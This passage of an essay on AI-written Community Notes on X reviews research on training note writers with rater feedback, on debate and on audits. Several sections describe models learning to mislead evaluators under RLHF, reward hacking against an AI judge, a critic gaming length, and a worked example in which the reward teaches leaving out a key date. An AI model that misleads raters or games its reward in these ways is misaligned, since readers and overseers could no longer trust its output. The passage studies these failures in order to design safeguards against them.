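The comparison is limited because notes are short, sourced and public, while the supervisors of an advanced AI system may have to judge thousands of lines of private code. There is also no evidence that AI note writers try to deceive anyone, and deception is a central worry in AI supervision. Supervision also gets harder as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which, across four simulated games, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A method that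 fails on notes will therefore probably fail on harder tasks, but success on notes is only weak evidence that it will work on them.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Li and colleagues propose a version for Community Notes called reinforcement learning from community feedback.

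A reward model learns from past notes and the ratings that contributors with different viewpoints gave them. It predicts how various types of user would rate a new draft, much as the network behind Supernotes does. The system combines the predicted ratings into an expected bridging score and uses it as the reward, so training makes high-scoring drafts more likely.

To avoid bland notes, Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding drafts that are new in style, framing or research, and having the model learn from human examples. These measures protect variety more than accuracy, since an unusual false note could also earn the novelty bonus. For accuracy, they suggest training writers to verify sources with tools and giving raters AI critics. X has adopted at least part of what they suggest by training its CN Grok writer on what people had found helpful, though Miller and colleagues describe that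 training only in general terms.

An invented example shows how the reward can go wrong. A post says that burglaries in a city have doubled because of a new bail law. Police figures show a rise of 4%, which began eight months before the law took effect. Draft A includes both the size of the rise and when it began, while Draft B includes only the size. The reward model simulates ten raters on each side, with factors of −0.8 for one side and 0.8 for the other, and a baseline of 0.2.

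| | Draft A: both facts | Draft B: only the 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted average rating, left-leaning raters | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Predicted average rating, right-leaning raters | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Expected bridging score | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The ratings add up to 11 above the baseline for Draft A and 13 for Draft B. Dividing each total by 28.97, as in the formula given earlier, gives scores of about 0.38 and 0.45. Only Draft B passes the 0.40 threshold, so training would teach the writer to leave out the date, the best evidence against blaming the law. A fact-checker going through Draft B sentence by sentence would find no errors.

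Leaving out the date may still be better for readers, who would see a partial correction instead of none. But the score doesn't favour the more informative note. The writer would have earned the same reward by keeping the date and winning over right-leaning raters with a source they trust.

### What training for approval does to accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely improved correctness.

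In one version of the reading task, wrong answers became more convincing after training, with evaluators accepting 65.1% of them, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to select or invent better-looking evidence and to argue more consistently. Evaluators could consult the passage, but this did not protect them when time was short. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

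Selecting drafts can have a similar effect without training the writer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults in which models argued for assigned political positions in conversation. In one condition, a reward model selected each reply from at least twelve candidates, choosing the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With open models from Meta, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

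The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since a model became more persuasive when it packed in more factual claims but not when it was told to use fabricated information. X's writer also selects drafts by predicted response, but its notes need approval from both sides and are limited to 280 characters, so the effect could be smaller.

In the closest parallel to simulated raters, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the preferences of twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Harmful content such as misrepresentation or disinformation increased in nine out of ten comparisons. The largest increase was in disinformation, which rose 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's social media posts, though it fell from 7.8% to 5.5% of the other's. Real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the untrained model's 56% of the time, so a model can learn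 from a simulated audience how to please real people.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team trained a model to solve maths problems, using a weaker, unchanging AI judge to mark its answers. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The team could detect the peak only because they had an answer key. A company training an AI note writer on ratings alone would see approval rise and would not know when to stop training.

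Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training on the true answers. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win nearly every time by writing at length. An AI critic that helps raters on X could likewise learn to sound convincing.

None of these experiments used a bridging reward. Requiring approval from both sides should remove some errors that one side would overlook, but not those that neither side can detect. Researchers could measure this effect by training one writer on majority approval and another on bridging, then having specialists compare the accuracy of notes with equal approval.

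### Helping judges who disagree

Debate has had some success with judges who hold opposing beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, who argued for a randomly chosen answer. Each arm had 448 sessions. The table shows how often judges were right.

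| Judges | Debate: before → after | Single adviser: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate clearly did better for mainstream judges. Sceptics improved by 7 points with debate and 5 with the adviser, and the difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance. Only 49% of the judges who started with the right answer still had it after the adviser argued for the wrong one, which suggests that a persuasive false note might also mislead readers. But the adviser was wrong about half the time by design, so the comparison understates how well a single AI source would do if it were usually right.

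*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 507 people and claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group had started ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve. Reviewing earlier work, Carro and colleagues note that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but helped less consistently when they had no such advantage. Raters on X can open the same links as an AI critic, so the critic may add little for raters who already read them.

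Another approach is to look for a statement that a divided group can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted group statements, and another predicted how strongly participants would endorse them. Participants then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

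Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups also became less divided, which did not happen in discussions without a mediator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that after participants' critiques, the AI tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight.

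The Habermas Machine and community feedback both work by predicting how much people will endorse each text and choosing the one with the highest prediction. However, a note has to be true, while a group statement only has to express what people think. The 56% result therefore supports using AI to draft acceptable wording, but it provides no evidence about accuracy.

Critics also object to the system's goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, did not think deliberation should aim for it. A separate study described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) found that people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it. Success with willing participants may therefore not extend to everyone whose judgement a system needs.

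### Keep the final judges independent of the writer

We cannot justify using human raters by claiming they are more accurate than AI. When Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the profiles and beliefs of human participants, the AI was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. In Carro and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the claims before reading any debate.

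A judge's independence from the writer can still matter more than its accuracy. Suppose that 10 of a writer's 100 notes are wrong. An independent judge that is right about 70% of both good and wrong notes approves 63 good notes and 3 wrong ones, so 4.5% of the approved notes are wrong. A judge built on the writer's own model might approve all 90 good notes but reject only 2 of the 10 wrong ones. It is right 92% of the time, but 8.2% of the notes it approves are wrong. The independent judge also rejects 27 good notes, a number X could reduce by combining several independent judges.

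Raters will use AI anyway, and some AI help is useful. X could record each person's rating before and after offering AI help, and choose a helper from a different developer than the AI note writer's. This would not fully prevent shared errors, because *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found them in mixed AI juries too. People should also keep rating separately. In Carro and colleagues' study, pooling individual votes after a debate gave 62.5% accuracy, while group discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy. Forcing a panel of AI judges to reach consensus lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

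### Audit accuracy separately from approval

Specialists could manage a blind review of displayed notes every few months. They would need to review about 750 notes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of wrong notes from 3% to 6%. At half an hour per note, that would take 375 hours for each period. The specialists should also check whether a note omits something that would change a reader's conclusion, because Draft B would otherwise pass.

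An audit brings back experts, and Community Notes was attractive partly because people saw those experts as biased. On a contested claim, one side may reject the auditors as well as the note. X can limit this problem by keeping the audit out of decisions about individual notes, choosing auditors with different politics and publishing their disagreements. Many of the questions are also narrow, such as whether a linked page supports the sentence that cites it. Models can do much of the routine checking. Hackenburg and colleagues used one to rate 466,769 claims, and on a subset its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

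Raters would benefit from learning whether the notes they rated were true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right or always wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, participants followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Community Notes tells raters what other raters think of a note, but not whether it was true.

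### Sample what the filters discard

The 1% sample of discarded drafts suggested earlier, about 1,650 notes, would be large enough to be useful. If raters found 2% of them helpful, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3% to 2.7%. X could then estimate that its filters were blocking between 2,200 and 4,400 helpful notes in four weeks, and decide whether that was acceptable.

The drawback is that X would knowingly show volunteers mostly bad drafts. Some could be false, and screenshots of them could spread, as they did with the note about the Boston protest. X could lower this risk by sending the drafts only to invited raters and excluding those that fail a source check, but it would then learn nothing about mistakes in that check. It would also have to exempt the sample from early deletion and from writers' quotas. X already randomises some of its AI submissions, so this should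 be practical.

### Spend human attention where predictions are uncertain

Careful judgement takes time, and Rahman and colleagues' tasks took about 11 minutes each. If ten raters spent that long on each of the roughly 100,000 notes proposed in four weeks, they would need more than 180,000 hours. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a similar limit in AI-mediated discussion, where AI speeds up the mediator's work but people must still read and respond.

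X could therefore reserve debates and extra ratings for notes on which its models are unsure. For example, a model might be confident about 900 of 1,000 notes and wrong on 18 of them, and unsure about the other 100 and wrong on 40. Checking the 100 uncertain notes would find 40 errors, while checking 100 of the confident cases would find about two. But the errors among the confident cases may be the most serious. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training the answering model led evaluators to accept more wrong answers with complete confidence, and a writer trained against a predictor could make the predictor overconfident in the same way. People should always review some randomly chosen notes, including those that every model rates highly.

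An average prediction of 50% can mean two things. The prediction may be uncertain, in which case a few more ratings are informative. Or the model may predict with high confidence that one side will approve the note and the other will refuse, in which case more ratings of the same note will probably only confirm the split.

### Treat lasting disagreement as information

Notes that divide raters now have the same status, Needs More Ratings, as notes nobody has rated. If divided notes had a separate status, writers would know that another note with the same wording is unlikely to help. Raters could also mark the sentence they object to. In the burglary example, this would show that both sides accept the 4% figure and disagree about the date.

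AI could help narrow a dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that reduces complex disagreements to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. The discussion tool Pol.is uses people's votes on statements to map where groups differ, without trying to produce one statement for everyone.

Showing the disagreement to readers is riskier. If X publicly labelled claims as disputed among contributors, any large enough group could make an established fact look doubtful. In Los Angeles, such a label would have cast doubt on an official vote count. X could show the disagreement to writers and raters first. For the Los Angeles rumour, it could have asked raters on both sides the narrower question of whether the county's records show 21,870 votes for Pratt in that batch. If both sides had said yes, a short note stating only that might have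 passed. If sceptical raters had said yes but did not trust the records, writers would have known to look for evidence from outside the county.
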